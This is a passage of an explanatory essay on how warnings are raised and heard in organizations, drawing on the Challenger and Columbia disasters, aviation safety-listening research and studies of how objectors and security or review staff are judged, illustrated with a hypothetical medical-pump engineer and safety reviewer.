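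The engineers assessing the damage needed images to show that the wing was in danger, but managers wanted evidence of danger before they would ask for images. The board noted that these engineers, like Thiokol's, found themselves "having to prove that the situation was unsafe".

Rodney Rocha, who had made one of the requests, drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and reminding colleagues of the NASA safety posters that urged staff to speak up. He never sent it to the managers concerned. He told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command and that, having raised the matter with one manager, he would defer to management's judgment. Other team members said they had expected peers and managers to ridicule them if they pressed further. NASA later created formal procedures for dissent.

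The doubts in the team's analysis also dropped out as it passed up to mission managers. One slide had a reassuring title about test data, but a line near the bottom gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches in the test. Mission managers heard in a spoken summary that the strike did not threaten the flight. Columbia broke up on its way home on February 1, killing its crew of seven.

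### Drift or override

*Safety Listening in High-Risk Situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) summarizes the Challenger launch as a case in which managers understood the engineers' concerns but waived them because similar problems had done no harm before. A different reading, cited in the 2019 review by Noort and colleagues, stresses self-censorship at Thiokol, whose final recommendation left out a concern the company had held earlier that evening.

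In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the launch to what she called the normalization of deviance, rather than to a knowing gamble. The joint's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the seals. When a shuttle came back with a damaged seal, engineers and managers studied it, found reasons to think there was still a margin of safety, and classed the risk as acceptable. They then compared the next damaged seal with the last one they had accepted, rather than with the original design. Over several years, by following the rules, the group came to accept damage that would have alarmed it at the start. Thiokol's engineers took part in this, so when they objected in January 1986, they were contradicting their own earlier judgments, with evidence that looked weak by the group's usual standards.

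Something similar could happen to Ruth's team. If it accepted one bad restart in 400 last year and two in the spring, three in 400 may look like a small change.

The two accounts imply different remedies. If managers knowingly override objectors, it should help to protect the objectors and give them the power to stop work from going ahead. But if a whole group has gradually come to accept lower standards, there may be no objector to protect, and someone from outside has to compare the product with what its designers first promised.

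Vaughan's account fits Columbia well, and the accident board drew explicitly on her work. The shuttle's original requirements did not allow foam to come off, yet it had done so on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had usable pictures. Managers had come to treat foam loss as a repair job between flights.

In the Challenger case, drift explains why NASA was still flying that joint in 1986, but it explains less well what happened during Thiokol's half hour off the line. Boisjoly and Thompson knew the same history as everyone else and still objected, so the drift was not complete. Thiokol's managers changed their answer after a customer complained, without learning anything new about seals. They knowingly overrode an objection, but the commission's evidence does not establish that they knowingly accepted a serious chance of killing the crew. They may well have believed that a joint that had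 survived 24 launches would survive another.

### What recipients do with a warning

The recipients of these warnings asked for proof, checked for paperwork or changed the subject. Research on such responses is young. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) summarizes the three psychologists' own review of 57 publications on safety listening. The review found 36 terms for safety listening, many of which, such as "willful blindness", presume a bad motive. Only two of the 46 empirical studies observed what recipients did in real situations. The rest relied on people's own reports or on their responses to invented situations.

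Pandolfo and colleagues therefore studied 45 transcripts of conversations among pilots, air traffic controllers and others before crashes and near misses. They identified 172 safety concerns and eventually sorted the responses into six types:

- **Implementing:** the listener does what the speaker asks, as when a crew taking off from the wrong runway stopped on a controller's order.
- **Declining:** the listener understands the request and refuses it. In 2009 a captain whose engines had both failed turned down a controller's offer of a runway and landed safely in the Hudson River.
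- **Questioning:** the listener asks what the speaker saw or meant.
- **Elaborating:** the listener adds information. When a first officer smelled burning wood, his colleague said he had smelled it too, and the crew worked out that the cargo was on fire.
- **Dismissing:** the listener ignores the concern or brushes it off. "I got it, back off," said one captain whose crew had warned of a stall, shortly before the plane stalled and crashed.
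- **Token listening:** the listener agrees but does not act on it. In 1962 a crew told to descend at once replied that it was descending, stayed too high and hit another aircraft.

Pandolfo and colleagues count the first four as engaging with the concern, so a manager can listen well and still say no. Ruth's manager would be declining if he explained that a nurse has to confirm the rate before any drug flows. If he thanked her warmly, opened a ticket and left the release unchanged, that would be token listening. Ham's inquiry about the images is hard to classify by this standard because she asked who had requested them rather than what had happened to the wing.

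When a concern gets a poor response, the speaker can repeat it more urgently or someone else can take it up. In 1999 a United Airlines crew, lost in fog after landing, told the controller several times that they were on a runway. She answered, "Please don't talk," and cleared another plane to take off. The second crew refused to move until someone worked out where the United plane was. A colleague might help Ruth in the same way by saying, "I'd like to see those restarts too."

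The six types leave out discrediting or punishing the speaker, which other researchers have described and which Boisjoly said happened to him. Conversations during a flight emergency last minutes and involve no pay reviews. Crews also train in communication and often share the danger, so they probably listen better than most managers. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* notes that in the Mid Staffordshire scandal, in which poor care at an English hospital killed many patients, the most common response was to acknowledge a concern and not correct it. An objector in an ordinary company is more likely to get that response than a shouted "back off".

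Good listening doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In nearly half of the 172 aviation accidents that Noort and colleagues studied (82), recipients responded well every time, even though disagreeing counted against listeners in the coding. In 33, recipients repeatedly responded badly. In *Safety listening*, Pandolfo (2025) analyzed 412 incidents and found that listening helped teams recover an accurate picture of what was happening, which made the outcomes less severe. Some of that link may come from severity limiting listening, because a crew in a hopeless emergency has little time to discuss anything.

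### Hindsight and the choice of disasters

Researchers keep studying the same few catastrophes, from Challenger to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. When managers override a warning and no accident follows, nobody holds a public inquiry that researchers could study.

Suppose engineers object before 20 of 100 launches, managers override them every time, and one launch ends in disaster. Even if the objections were unrelated to the real danger, there would be a one in five chance that the disaster followed one of them, and the inquiry would then find an ignored warning. A single case is therefore weak evidence that the objections were sound. Judging them requires knowing how the other 19 launches went and how many disasters came without an objection. The comparison of all 24 earlier shuttle flights is more convincing than Boisjoly's memo because it includes the launches on which nothing went wrong.

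Hindsight also affects which warnings people notice. The Columbia board found that the shuttle had 4,222 components whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and that NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. After an accident, people know which of those records to look at. Similarly, Pandolfo and colleagues counted only concerns relevant to the cause that investigators later identified. They would not have counted a pilot's concern about fuel if the plane then flew into a mountain for an unrelated reason.

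Knowing the outcome can change how a response looks. The researchers found dismissal and token listening hard to recognize from a single exchange, and often had to consult later events or the accident report. In 2017, for example, an Air Canada crew asked about lights on its runway, and the controller replied that nobody else was there. The answer would have been a good one if the plane had been lined up with the runway, but it was lined up with a taxiway full of aircraft. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing 15 of the 45 incidents from flights that ended without damage or deaths, but all 45 still involved a real hazard and a spoken concern.

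It is unfair to blame Ham for not knowing that the wing had a hole in it, since no one knew. But she could have asked the engineers why they wanted pictures, and she had reason to ask regardless of what the pictures would have shown.

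## How colleagues and managers judge the person who objects

Suppose Ruth's manager asks what she saw, passes her numbers up without softening them and gets her the two weeks. One colleague still has to cancel a trip, another has to explain the delay to a hospital, and when her manager writes her review in the spring, he will remember her as the person who stopped the release. Even if everyone means well, impressions like these can affect how seriously people take her next warning.

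### Disliking the messenger

*Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on how people judge someone who delivers bad news they didn't cause. *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes several of them. In the simplest, participants could win $2 depending on whether a research assistant picked an odd or an even number from a hat. The assistant handed the number to a colleague, who only read it out. Participants who lost rated this colleague less likeable than winners did.

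The dislike was specific to the messenger. In another experiment, people imagined getting the result of a skin biopsy from one nurse while a second nurse was there to book the next appointment. When the news was bad, only the nurse who delivered it became less likeable. John and colleagues also found that the effect was distinct from how people ordinarily react to information they disagree with.

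The researchers' explanation for why people dislike the bearer of bad news is that people want to make sense of chance events and partly do so by finding someone nearby to hold responsible. Bad news increased this wish in participants, and when the researchers strengthened it, participants disliked the messenger more. Surprise also increased the dislike. Travelers who imagined a three-hour flight delay were harder on the employee who announced it if another plane had taken their slot than if all flights were still leaving in order. In another experiment, people bet 50 cents on whether a newspaper headline would have an odd or even number of words. Those who lost tended to think that the assistant who told them so had hoped they would lose.

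Ruth is easier to blame than any of these messengers. She ran a test nobody had asked for, without which there would have been no bad news that week, and she also wants a delay. A colleague whose trip was canceled might wonder whether she enjoys delivering bad news. But the participants judged strangers after a few seconds' contact, while Ruth's colleagues have years of other evidence about her. The experiments don't show how long the dislike lasts. In one of them, people also judged the messenger as less competent, which would matter more than likeability in a performance review.

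### Challenging the plan and defending it

Ethan Burris studied managers' judgments more directly in 2012. He separated challenging voice, which tries to change accepted policies or practices, from supportive voice, which defends them. Ruth's objection is both challenging and prohibitive, but the terms differ, since a proposal to reorganize the test lab would be challenging without being prohibitive.

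Institute for PR's *Upward Communication* summarizes three studies by Burris. The first covered 281 restaurant managers and the supervisors who rated them. Supervisors gave better ratings to managers who used supportive voice and more often rated those who used challenging voice as poor performers. In the second, 45 business students and working professionals played the part of a manager and read what an employee had said. They considered a challenging employee less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and they were less willing to adopt the employee's ideas. In the third, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how to supply a bookstore chain's new music department. Challengers again got lower performance ratings and less support for their suggestions. Burris concluded that perceptions of loyalty and threat both helped explain the results, though in different ways.

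*Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025) reproduces the restaurant study's questionnaire. The statements meant to capture supportive voice are about keeping well informed, getting involved and encouraging others to get involved, and none mentions defending a policy. The study may therefore have compared people who challenge their bosses with people who are keen and engaged. The experiments avoid this problem because Burris decided what the employee said.

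However, Nieberle and Fladerer reviewed 163 articles on the consequences of employees speaking up, and most of the evidence on performance ratings linked speaking up to better ratings. In one study, job applicants who mentioned having spoken up in the past received higher salary recommendations.

The findings conflict partly because researchers made different comparisons. Burris compared people who challenged a plan with people who supported it. Other researchers compared people who spoke with people who kept quiet, and found that speakers gained status because they seemed assertive and concerned for others. Ruth could therefore rank above a colleague who stays silent in meetings and below one who defends the release date. But her manager would never have known about the restarts if she had said nothing, so he is more likely to compare her with an engineer who finished the assigned work on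 time.

What people say matters more. Nieberle and Fladerer point out that most researchers measured promotive voice, which means suggesting improvements, even when their theories were about speaking up in general. Many of the favorable findings about speaking up may therefore not apply to someone who asks to stop a release.

### Warnings and suggestions

Chamberlin, Newton and LePine (2017) pooled the results of earlier studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms*. When they counted all constructive voice together, they found a moderate association between speaking up more and performing better. If the correlation were 0.3, a size psychologists often call moderate, someone in the more outspoken half of a workforce would have about a 60% chance of also being in the better-performing half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The association was no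 longer statistically significant once Chamberlin and colleagues took into account how well people did their assigned tasks and how much they helped beyond them. Speaking up may therefore have added little to the ratings of people who were already good at their jobs.

When analyzed separately, promotive voice (suggesting improvements) was associated with better job performance and prohibitive voice (warning about problems) with worse. This is the most relevant statistical result for Ruth, but it doesn't prove that her warning would lower her rating. Managers may mark people down for raising problems, but people may also raise more problems because their unit is badly run, or because they are unhappy and doing poorly.

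The standard questionnaire may exaggerate the contrast. In the version that Nieberle and Fladerer reproduce, several promotive items are about "constructive" suggestions, so a manager who agrees with them is already praising the employee. One of the prohibitive items is about daring to point out problems "even if that would hamper relationships with other colleagues", and another mentions embarrassing people. These items poorly describe an employee who raises problems without upsetting anyone. None of the five prohibitive items mentions physical danger.

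That omission could matter, because a manager who resents criticism of a supply plan might welcome a warning that saves a patient. *A Multidimensional Conceptualization of Employee Safety Voice* notes that employees usually have a stronger moral obligation to raise safety concerns than other workplace issues. The paper proposes dividing safety voice into promotive, preventive, prohibitive and hostile kinds. The division might help researchers separate a sober warning from an attack, but somebody has to classify each remark. "We can't ship this" may sound prohibitive to Omar and hostile to a program director who has promised the pump to 30 hospitals.

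A manager and an employee may also disagree about how much the employee has spoken up. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* found that employees got worse performance ratings when they thought they spoke up more than their managers thought they did, and better ratings when they thought they spoke up less. An engineer may believe she has warned her manager three times, when he remembers one warning and two complaints about the test rig. She would then be known as a complainer without having got her message across.

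### Status, leadership and gender

In *The Social Consequences of Voice*, McClean, Martin and colleagues studied how speaking up affects whether others see someone as a leader. They studied military cadets competing in teams, then ran an experiment in which people listened to a man or a woman reading the same words. Men who offered new ideas gained status, and others were more likely to see them as leaders. Women who offered new ideas did not benefit in this way, and neither men nor women benefited from pointing out problems.

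The gender gap was in the credit for suggestions, so Ruth would not necessarily be penalized more for her warning than a male colleague would. But she may have less standing when she gives it. If both have spent five years proposing improvements, he may have built a reputation that makes people listen to his bad news, while she has not. This is an inference from the findings, since the researchers did not follow anyone for five years.

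The pattern for women varies. In a later study covered by Nieberle and Fladerer's review, managers thought women more competent when what they said went against gender stereotypes, for example by focusing on the task rather than on relationships. A blunt technical warning might therefore make Ruth seem more competent to managers.

In another study in the review, colleagues saw people who made suggestions as more ethical, but not people who raised concerns. Colleagues may see only a delay when someone holds up a release to protect strangers, even though the objector may assume that everyone recognizes the motive.

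The objector's own reaction can make matters worse. *The social aftershocks of voice* reports two experiments and a study that followed pairs of coworkers day by day. People felt proud after making suggestions but anxious after raising concerns, because they were unsure where they stood with others. These feelings affected how much they avoided their colleagues for the rest of the day, which in turn affected how much they helped them. Ruth might eat lunch at her desk after the meeting because she fears people are annoyed with her, and her colleagues might then decide she is unfriendly.

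### Colleagues who have already signed off

Ruth's teammate Ines has more reason than most to dislike what Ruth found, because Ines tested the restart code in March, saw no failures in 100 restarts and approved it.

*The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (2008), by Benoît Monin, Pamela Sawyer and Matthew Marquez, reports four studies of how people react to someone who refuses on principle to do something they have done themselves. In the first, participants who had given a speech against their own views disliked a person who had refused to give one, while observers preferred the refuser to someone who complied. In the second, participants did a detective exercise in which the evidence pointed to a Black suspect. Those who had completed it disliked a person who had refused on the grounds that it was racist, but observers did not.

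The third study suggested that people who had gone along disliked the refuser partly because they expected the refuser to look down on them. In the fourth study, participants who had first written about a trait or value important to them did not show this dislike. Monin and colleagues concluded that a refusal contains an implicit reproach, which threatens other people's good opinion of themselves.

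Ines could hear a reproach in Ruth's report of three failures, even if Ruth never mentions the sign-off. But Ines did nothing wrong. If the pump fails after three of every 400 restarts, a test of 100 restarts has about a 47% chance of showing no failures. It would be kind and truthful for Ruth to tell her so. The objection would have been easier still to raise before anyone had signed off, because nobody could have taken it as a reproach.

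If the laboratory result carries over to workplaces, an objector's reputation will be worst among the people closest to the decision. A hospital pharmacist or an engineer in another division may admire Ruth, but they don't write her performance review. Boisjoly's treatment at Thiokol and his later award fit this pattern, though Thiokol may have treated him that way because he testified to the commission.

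The comparison is limited because Monin and colleagues studied people who refused to do something they considered wrong, whereas Ruth is reporting a test result that others can check. Her colleagues may feel less accused if she cites a number than if she cites a principle. Three 2022 studies by Chen and Treviño, which Nieberle and Fladerer review, are closer to the workplace. Coworkers who saw someone object to an ethical violation felt tense, worried or afraid, while those who saw someone suggest a way to uphold ethical standards felt moved and inspired. Coworkers spoke up in support only of the people who made suggestions. Ruth would probably do better saying "this could hurt a patient, and here is the log" than "it would be wrong to ship this", though nobody seems to have compared those two wordings.

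### What changes the judgment

Nieberle and Fladerer's review describes many conditions under which people judge a speaker more kindly. The last column of the table is an inference about who could change each condition.

| Condition | Finding | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Remedy | Coworkers like speakers more if they offer a solution and not only a problem | The speaker, if a solution exists |
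| Timing | Coworkers find early contributions more constructive, and speakers gain more influence while a team is generating ideas than while it is carrying them out | Partly whoever schedules the testing |
| Setting | Managers find public voice more threatening than private voice | The speaker |
| Hierarchy | Managers feel more threatened by people who go over their heads, and like them less | The speaker, unless the manager won't act |
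| Trust | Coworkers like speakers more if they find them trustworthy | Both sides, over years |
| The manager's security | Managers who doubt their own ability to lead, or who are defensive, are less willing to ask for opinions | The manager and whoever promoted him |

Ruth does badly on some of these through no fault of her own. She objected nine days before the release, which is late, but a tester can only test the version that exists. She also can't offer a solution, because she doesn't yet know the cause. She needs more time, and her colleagues may see the delay as the problem.

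Despite the advice to bring a solution, researchers found that managers had more trouble processing messages that combined a concern with a suggestion than messages that contained only one of them, and were less likely to support the combined messages. The findings on coworkers and managers may be compatible, since liking and support are different outcomes. But many of the experiments in the field used combined messages, so it is hard to say how people would react to a plain warning.

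Expertise seems to protect objectors less than engineers might hope. In one study, how much managers liked a speaker did not depend on the speaker's expertise. Expertise may still make the message more convincing, and managers were more likely to support an idea when they had the competence to act on it themselves. So Ruth's long experience with pumps would help more if her manager had once written control software.

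Knowing the manager well may not help much, either. According to Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships*, leaders were no more receptive to challenging messages from employees with whom they felt a strong relationship, and those employees were no more willing to speak up. The researchers had expected to find both effects.

The manager's reaction then affects how coworkers react. Support from a manager can make a speaker look more competent, but it can also lead to envy and gossip, especially when coworkers think the person spoke up for personal gain. In one study, people whose ideas a manager had turned down spoke up again only if the manager had explained the refusal sensitively. *Speaking up at Work* (2026) examines how a supervisor's endorsement and fairness affect employees' emotions and work. A supervisor's response also matters for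 promotions, where being seen as difficult can hurt someone's chances even if they have no bad ratings.

### Advice on tact

Much of the advice to objectors is about how to phrase things. In *Why "Truth-Tellers" Fail (and How They Can Succeed)*, Batista (2022) argues that people who want others to hear hard truths must take human psychology into account, starting with the fact that likeable people are more influential. He calls ignoring such facts "magical thinking". He cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who recommends building likeability through similarity and praise. Batista distinguishes likeability from deference, which can undermine a speaker's authority.

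There is some evidence that wording helps. In the experiments by John and colleagues, people disliked messengers less when they knew the messengers meant well. The psychology blogger jdt notes in *The Bearer of Bad News* that an apology or an expression of sympathy was not enough, and advises messengers to make clear that they want what the listener wants. Ruth could begin by telling her manager that she wants the pump in hospitals as much as he does.

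*Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* also found a benefit, but a slight one. Thirty-four participants who were criticized for selfish decisions thought the criticism a little less unfair when the critic stated an intention to help than when the critic stated no intention (coefficient 0.09). Critics who claimed to be morally superior did no worse than critics who said nothing about their motives. Ruth loses nothing by saying she means well, but it probably won't be enough to make people accept an unwelcome warning.

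In research reviewed by Nieberle and Fladerer, managers were more willing to support ideas when they were phrased as questions, and also when they were direct and explicit. Ruth can do both by stating the fact and asking about the decision: "The pump ran at the wrong rate after three of 400 restarts. Should we ship before we know why?" She would also do better to talk about the pump than about her manager's judgment, because managers felt more threatened when a speaker explicitly disagreed with their proposal than when the speaker stuck to the task. In many experiments on threat, the employee was answering a plan the manager had just put forward, so some of the hostility toward objectors in this research may be a reaction to being personally contradicted.

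Tact becomes dangerous when it weakens the message. An engineer who asks "Do we feel fully comfortable about restarts?" would threaten nobody but tell her manager almost nothing, and the people above him would then soften it further. Restraint doesn't reliably work either. Columbia's polite engineers and Thiokol's insistent ones both failed to change the decision, so tone probably didn't determine the outcome in either case.

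The advice also puts the work on the person with the least power and time. Ruth has only nine days to become likeable. Some engineers are blunt, shy or working in a second language, and others have used up their colleagues' patience on a false alarm. None of this affects whether the pump is safe, so a manager who acts mainly on warnings from charming people is choosing which dangers to address for reasons unrelated to the danger. The advice also lets him blame the way Ruth raised the problem if the pump later hurts someone.

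Tact is still sensible advice for an engineer like Ruth who has to raise an objection tomorrow, because she can change her opening sentence but not her manager's character. Relying on tact is a poor policy for a company, though, because one director may receive warnings from 40 engineers, and it should be easier to teach the director to ask a blunt engineer for the log than to teach all 40 to be tactful.

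Managers can also avoid adding to the workload of the person who gave the warning. In one study in the review, managers supported employees' ideas by assigning the employees to carry them out. The employees became overloaded, regretted having spoken and spoke up less afterward. If Ruth has to fix the fault alone on top of her normal work because she found it, Ines will notice and may be less willing to raise a concern herself.

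Coworkers can help by publicly endorsing a colleague's contribution. Researchers found that others gave the colleague higher status after such an endorsement. The effect held for men and women, and for concerns as well as suggestions. Endorsers also gained status compared with people who kept quiet, promoted themselves or added ideas of their own. Ines's sign-off gives her the most reason to resent Ruth, but she could improve both their reputations by saying in the meeting that she thinks the restarts need another look.

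## Why security, testing and review staff are seen as blockers

Ruth delayed one release, and her colleagues will probably forgive her. Omar, the safety reviewer, may delay several a year, and so may the company's testers, security staff, privacy specialists and lawyers. Software teams usually use "blocker" to mean a task or fault that stops other work until somebody deals with it. When people call Omar a blocker, they are thinking more about how long he takes than about what he finds.

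### The end of the line

A change to the pump's software starts as a pull request, a programmer's request to add new code to the shared version. Another programmer reads the code and may ask for corrections. Testers try out the assembled product. Security staff look for ways an attacker could misuse it, and privacy staff check what it does with patients' data. Lawyers check the contracts and the manual's claims, and Omar signs last. Companies arrange these steps differently and can run some at the same time, but many reviewers need something nearly finished to review, so they work close to the release date.

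Suppose the plan gives the programmers ten weeks and Omar, the safety reviewer, three. The programmers finish two weeks late, which leaves Omar one week. He must either do three weeks' work in that week or take his full three weeks and delay the release by two. If he delays it, the status report will read "waiting for safety review" for those two weeks. That is accurate, but it makes Omar look responsible for a delay that the programmers caused.

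Programmers also face more holdups than any single reviewer sees. If five kinds of review each independently stop one release in ten, the five together will stop about 41% of releases, even though each reviewer could honestly say that he rarely stops one.

### More code, the same reviewers

AI coding tools have made the wait for code review longer. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a study by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who examined records of work by 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026. *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents* (Cross, 2026) reports that at firms using AI coding agents, the amount of code rose by up to 30% but review time rose by 49%. The rate at which reviewers formally requested changes nearly doubled from 13%.

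A modest increase in code can cause a long wait for review. If reviewers can check 100 changes a week and programmers start submitting 130, 300 changes will be waiting after ten weeks. A new change will then wait about three weeks, even though the reviewers are working as fast as before.

In a survey of reviewers for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that in a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the LeadDev survey.

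*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590. Of those who compared their reviewing with the time before AI-written code, 71% said it had shifted toward larger questions such as design and intent. They also tended to say that code authors now discussed designs with them less in advance. Reviewers who first see a design in finished code can't object to it before it is built. Developers who used AI to review code had no less trouble keeping up than those who did not.

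More encouragingly for objectors, 31% of respondents said authors took comments on their code less personally than before, while 12% disagreed. One possible reason raised in the interviews is that people feel less ownership of code that an AI wrote. The survey covered one company, and only about 9% of those invited gave usable answers, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), reviewers under time pressure may skim, miss defects or approve changes they have barely read. An overloaded reviewer can therefore delay releases and still let dangerous faults through.

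### What reviewers hear about themselves

For *CISOs and Organisational Culture*, Ashenden and Sasse interviewed five chief information security officers (the executives in charge of protecting an organization's data and systems) in oil, banking, insurance, media and government. One worried that colleagues would see security as "an impediment to doing business", and all five thought security was hard to sell. But Ashenden and Sasse could not tell where this belief came from. Most of the officers sent messages to employees without finding out how employees received them, and only one described asking employees directly.

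The two researchers also suggested that senior managers may benefit from treating security as a specialist subject. A company can appoint a security chief to satisfy its regulators, and its managers can then bypass the rules by saying that other business is more important. If so, calling Omar a blocker may be convenient for managers as well as a sign of irritation.

*Privacy Champions in Software Teams* (Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea, 2021) gives more direct accounts of what colleagues say. It draws on 2020 interviews with 12 members of software teams whom others had nominated as advocates for users' privacy. Eleven had met indifference or hostility, and nine described conflicts between privacy and deadlines, costs or other features. One recalled colleagues asking, "Users don't care, nobody cares, why are you bothering me about this?" Some thought attitudes were improving, partly because of new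 privacy laws.

Haney and Lutters (2018), in *It's Scary…It's Confusing…It's Dull*, studied how security advocates deal with such reactions. They interviewed 28 people who promote security as a major part of their job, most with over ten years' experience. The title comes from one advocate's account of how audiences see security. According to Haney's (2019) slides on the study, advocates try to make security less scary by being honest about risks and telling people what they can do about them. They try to make it less confusing by translating technical terms and recommending practical steps, and less dull by telling stories about real people. They also stressed that listeners have to trust them first. The study did not examine whether listeners behaved more safely afterward.

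Reinfelder, Landwirth and Benenson (2019), in *Security Managers Are Not the Enemy Either*, found that security managers cared whether employees could use security measures easily, but that their organizations had no structure for involving employees in planning them.

Most of this evidence comes from people who feel unwelcome, not from the colleagues who supposedly resent them. None of these studies asked about software testers. Testers probably face some of the same resentment because they also report problems near a deadline, but their findings are often easier to check than a warning about a future attack.

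### Twenty objections, one disaster avoided

Suppose Omar raises 20 objections over a few years. Each costs the company $0.5 million in delay and has a 5% chance of being right, in which case the delay averts a $40 million loss. The 20 delays cost $10 million. On average, one of the 20 objections is right, so the expected saving is $40 million and the expected net gain is $30 million.

An objection breaks even when its chance of being right is $0.5 million / $40 million, or 1.25%. Omar could therefore be wrong 79 times out of 80 without costing the company money on average.

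His colleagues mostly see delay, because on average 19 of his 20 objections produce nothing else. If the objections are independent, there is about a 36% chance that all 20 are wrong, even though he judged each one well. When he is right, his colleagues see a fault and a late release, but not the $40 million loss, because it never happened. They may reasonably wonder whether a nurse would have noticed the wrong rate in time.

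The calculation assumes that the delay always averts the loss when Omar is right, that nobody else would have caught the fault, and that the company counts the full $40 million, including the harm to patients. It also treats a $40 million loss as exactly 80 times as bad as a $0.5 million delay. A small company that such a loss would bankrupt should accept even more false alarms. Changing the other assumptions can matter a great deal:

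| Case | Cost of 20 delays | Expected saving | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original figures | $10 million | $40 million | 1.25% |
| Delay averts only half of the real losses | $10 million | $20 million | 2.5% |
| The company pays only $5 million of each loss | $10 million | $5 million | 10% |
| Omar objects early, when a change costs $50,000 | $1 million | $40 million | 0.125% |

When the company pays only $5 million, patients and hospitals bear the other $35 million. Omar's objections are still worthwhile overall, but they lose the company money. A finance director who looks only at the company's accounts could therefore see him as a blocker, even though he is right about the pump.

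Real reviewers don't know these probabilities. For *Perfect is the Enemy of Good* (2025), Kimberly Ruth, Veronica Rivera and colleagues interviewed 16 current and former security chiefs at American organizations in 2023. Several said they could not measure what they most wanted to know, and one asked how anyone could count the incidents that good practices had prevented. Some judged their success by how many projects they had completed, which doesn't show that the projects were worth doing. Executives have to act on a security chief's predictions without being able to check them. *Cyber security is a dark art* (2022), based on interviews with 15 security chiefs and six other senior leaders, describes the chief as the organization's "soothsayer".

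### The developers' side

Some of developers' complaints are justified. They tend to notice security's delays and restrictions sooner than its benefits, according to *DASP* (2022), but the delays and false alarms are real. One of the chiefs interviewed by Kimberly Ruth and colleagues said that services for assessing suppliers' security produced a massive number of false positives, which wasted the security staff's own time. Developers who test their own software have similar trouble. *Investigating Developer-Reported Software Security Testing Challenges* (2026), which analyzed 17,743 questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, identified the meaning and reliability of security findings as one of the main topics.

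Vague demands are another problem. One of the privacy champions in the study by Tahaei and colleagues said that requirements based on legal documents were "very, very fuzzy" and gave engineers little idea of what to do. Another had to say how many users a product must group together to keep them anonymous, but his company had not managed to settle on a number, such as three or 100. If Omar writes "ensure safe behavior after power loss", the programmers can't tell when they have finished. They could work with "no wrong rates in 1,000 restarts", even if they thought the number too high.

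Developers also point out that reviewers don't lose money from the delays they cause. Omar keeps his salary when the release slips, and staying silent is riskier for him than objecting. Suppose ten of his 20 objections each have a 9.5% chance of being right. The other ten, which he raises mainly to protect himself, each have a 0.5% chance. His objections still have an average chance of 5%, but the weak ten cost $5 million in delay and save only $2 million in expectation, so the company would be $3 million better off without them. His average therefore doesn't justify each individual objection.

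Some security requirements do little to reduce risk. One security chief's company held no credit card numbers but was certified to handle card data because customers wanted the certificate for their own audits. An insurer asked another chief to attest that his company fixed critical vulnerabilities within 24 hours, which he said nobody could do. One advocate in Haney's slides thought security people did many things only because everyone else seemed to. Half of the chiefs in the study by Kimberly Ruth and colleagues thought complying with formal standards helped security or was closely aligned with it, but half also thought it slowed security down or was not enough.

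Employees often bypass rules that interfere with their work. Hielscher, Schöps and colleagues point out in *Lacking the Tools and Support to Fix Friction* that employees do this to protect the organization's productivity as well as their own. *Security dialogues* (2016) found through interviews that poor contact between security staff and other employees often left both sides distrustful, and that some employees then avoided security altogether.

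Avoiding reviewers makes late objections more likely. One security chief learned of a new personnel application only after it had gone live, and found that it was sending out passwords in unprotected emails. If programmers stop telling Omar about their plans because he causes delays, he will discover more problems in the final week and cause longer delays.

### Earlier, closer and easier

In the table, objecting early cut the cost of each delay by 90%, which is the main argument for involving reviewers from the start. Most privacy champions thought that discussing privacy in design reviews did more to improve products and teach developers than company-wide awareness programs or training for new staff. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues rated moving work back to authors and tools among the most helpful strategies, for example by having authors check their code before a colleague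 sees it. Both findings are based on people's opinions of what had helped, not on a count of dangerous faults.

Early review can't catch everything. No design meeting would have revealed Ruth's restart fault, so reviewers still need enough time at the end. But a manager who invites Omar to the first meeting may feel entitled to cut his three weeks to one.

Training helps less if developers already know roughly what to do. In a German interview study, *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025), participants mentioned problems with processes and organization 34 times and the complexity of security 32 times. They mentioned a lack of knowledge or staff only five times.

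Some companies embed champions, who are members of a product team who promote security or privacy alongside their ordinary work or as a formal role. Champions know the code, hear about plans early and can raise concerns informally. They also know how the team really works, whereas Becker, Parkin and Sasse (2017) observed in *Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture* that security managers often write policies from the official description of a process. The privacy champions generally recommended a collaborative tone and thought that shaming developers did not work, but they disagreed about enforcement. Some thought developers would skip the extra work unless senior managers insisted, while others said that unexplained rules became "a box-ticking exercise".

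Champions can also give everyone else an excuse to stop thinking about the problem. *DASP* describes how developers usually ignore security or leave it to whoever holds the security role on their team. The champion often reports to the manager whose deadline is at risk, and may get little credit for the extra work. One woman had to send her opinions to her director, who raised them in meetings. It is hard to judge how well champions do overall. Tahaei and colleagues recruited people whose coworkers admired their advocacy, so their sample was less likely to include champions who had given up. According to *Field Report*, only 6% of privacy teams have a well-established program.

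It may be better to make the safe choice the easy one. At one company, employees who logged in with a physical security key no longer had to change their passwords regularly, so they were safer and had less to do. The pump company could have a machine cut the power 400 times on every new version and reject any version that ran at the wrong rate. The programmers would learn of the fault the same day, and nobody would be disliked for reporting it.

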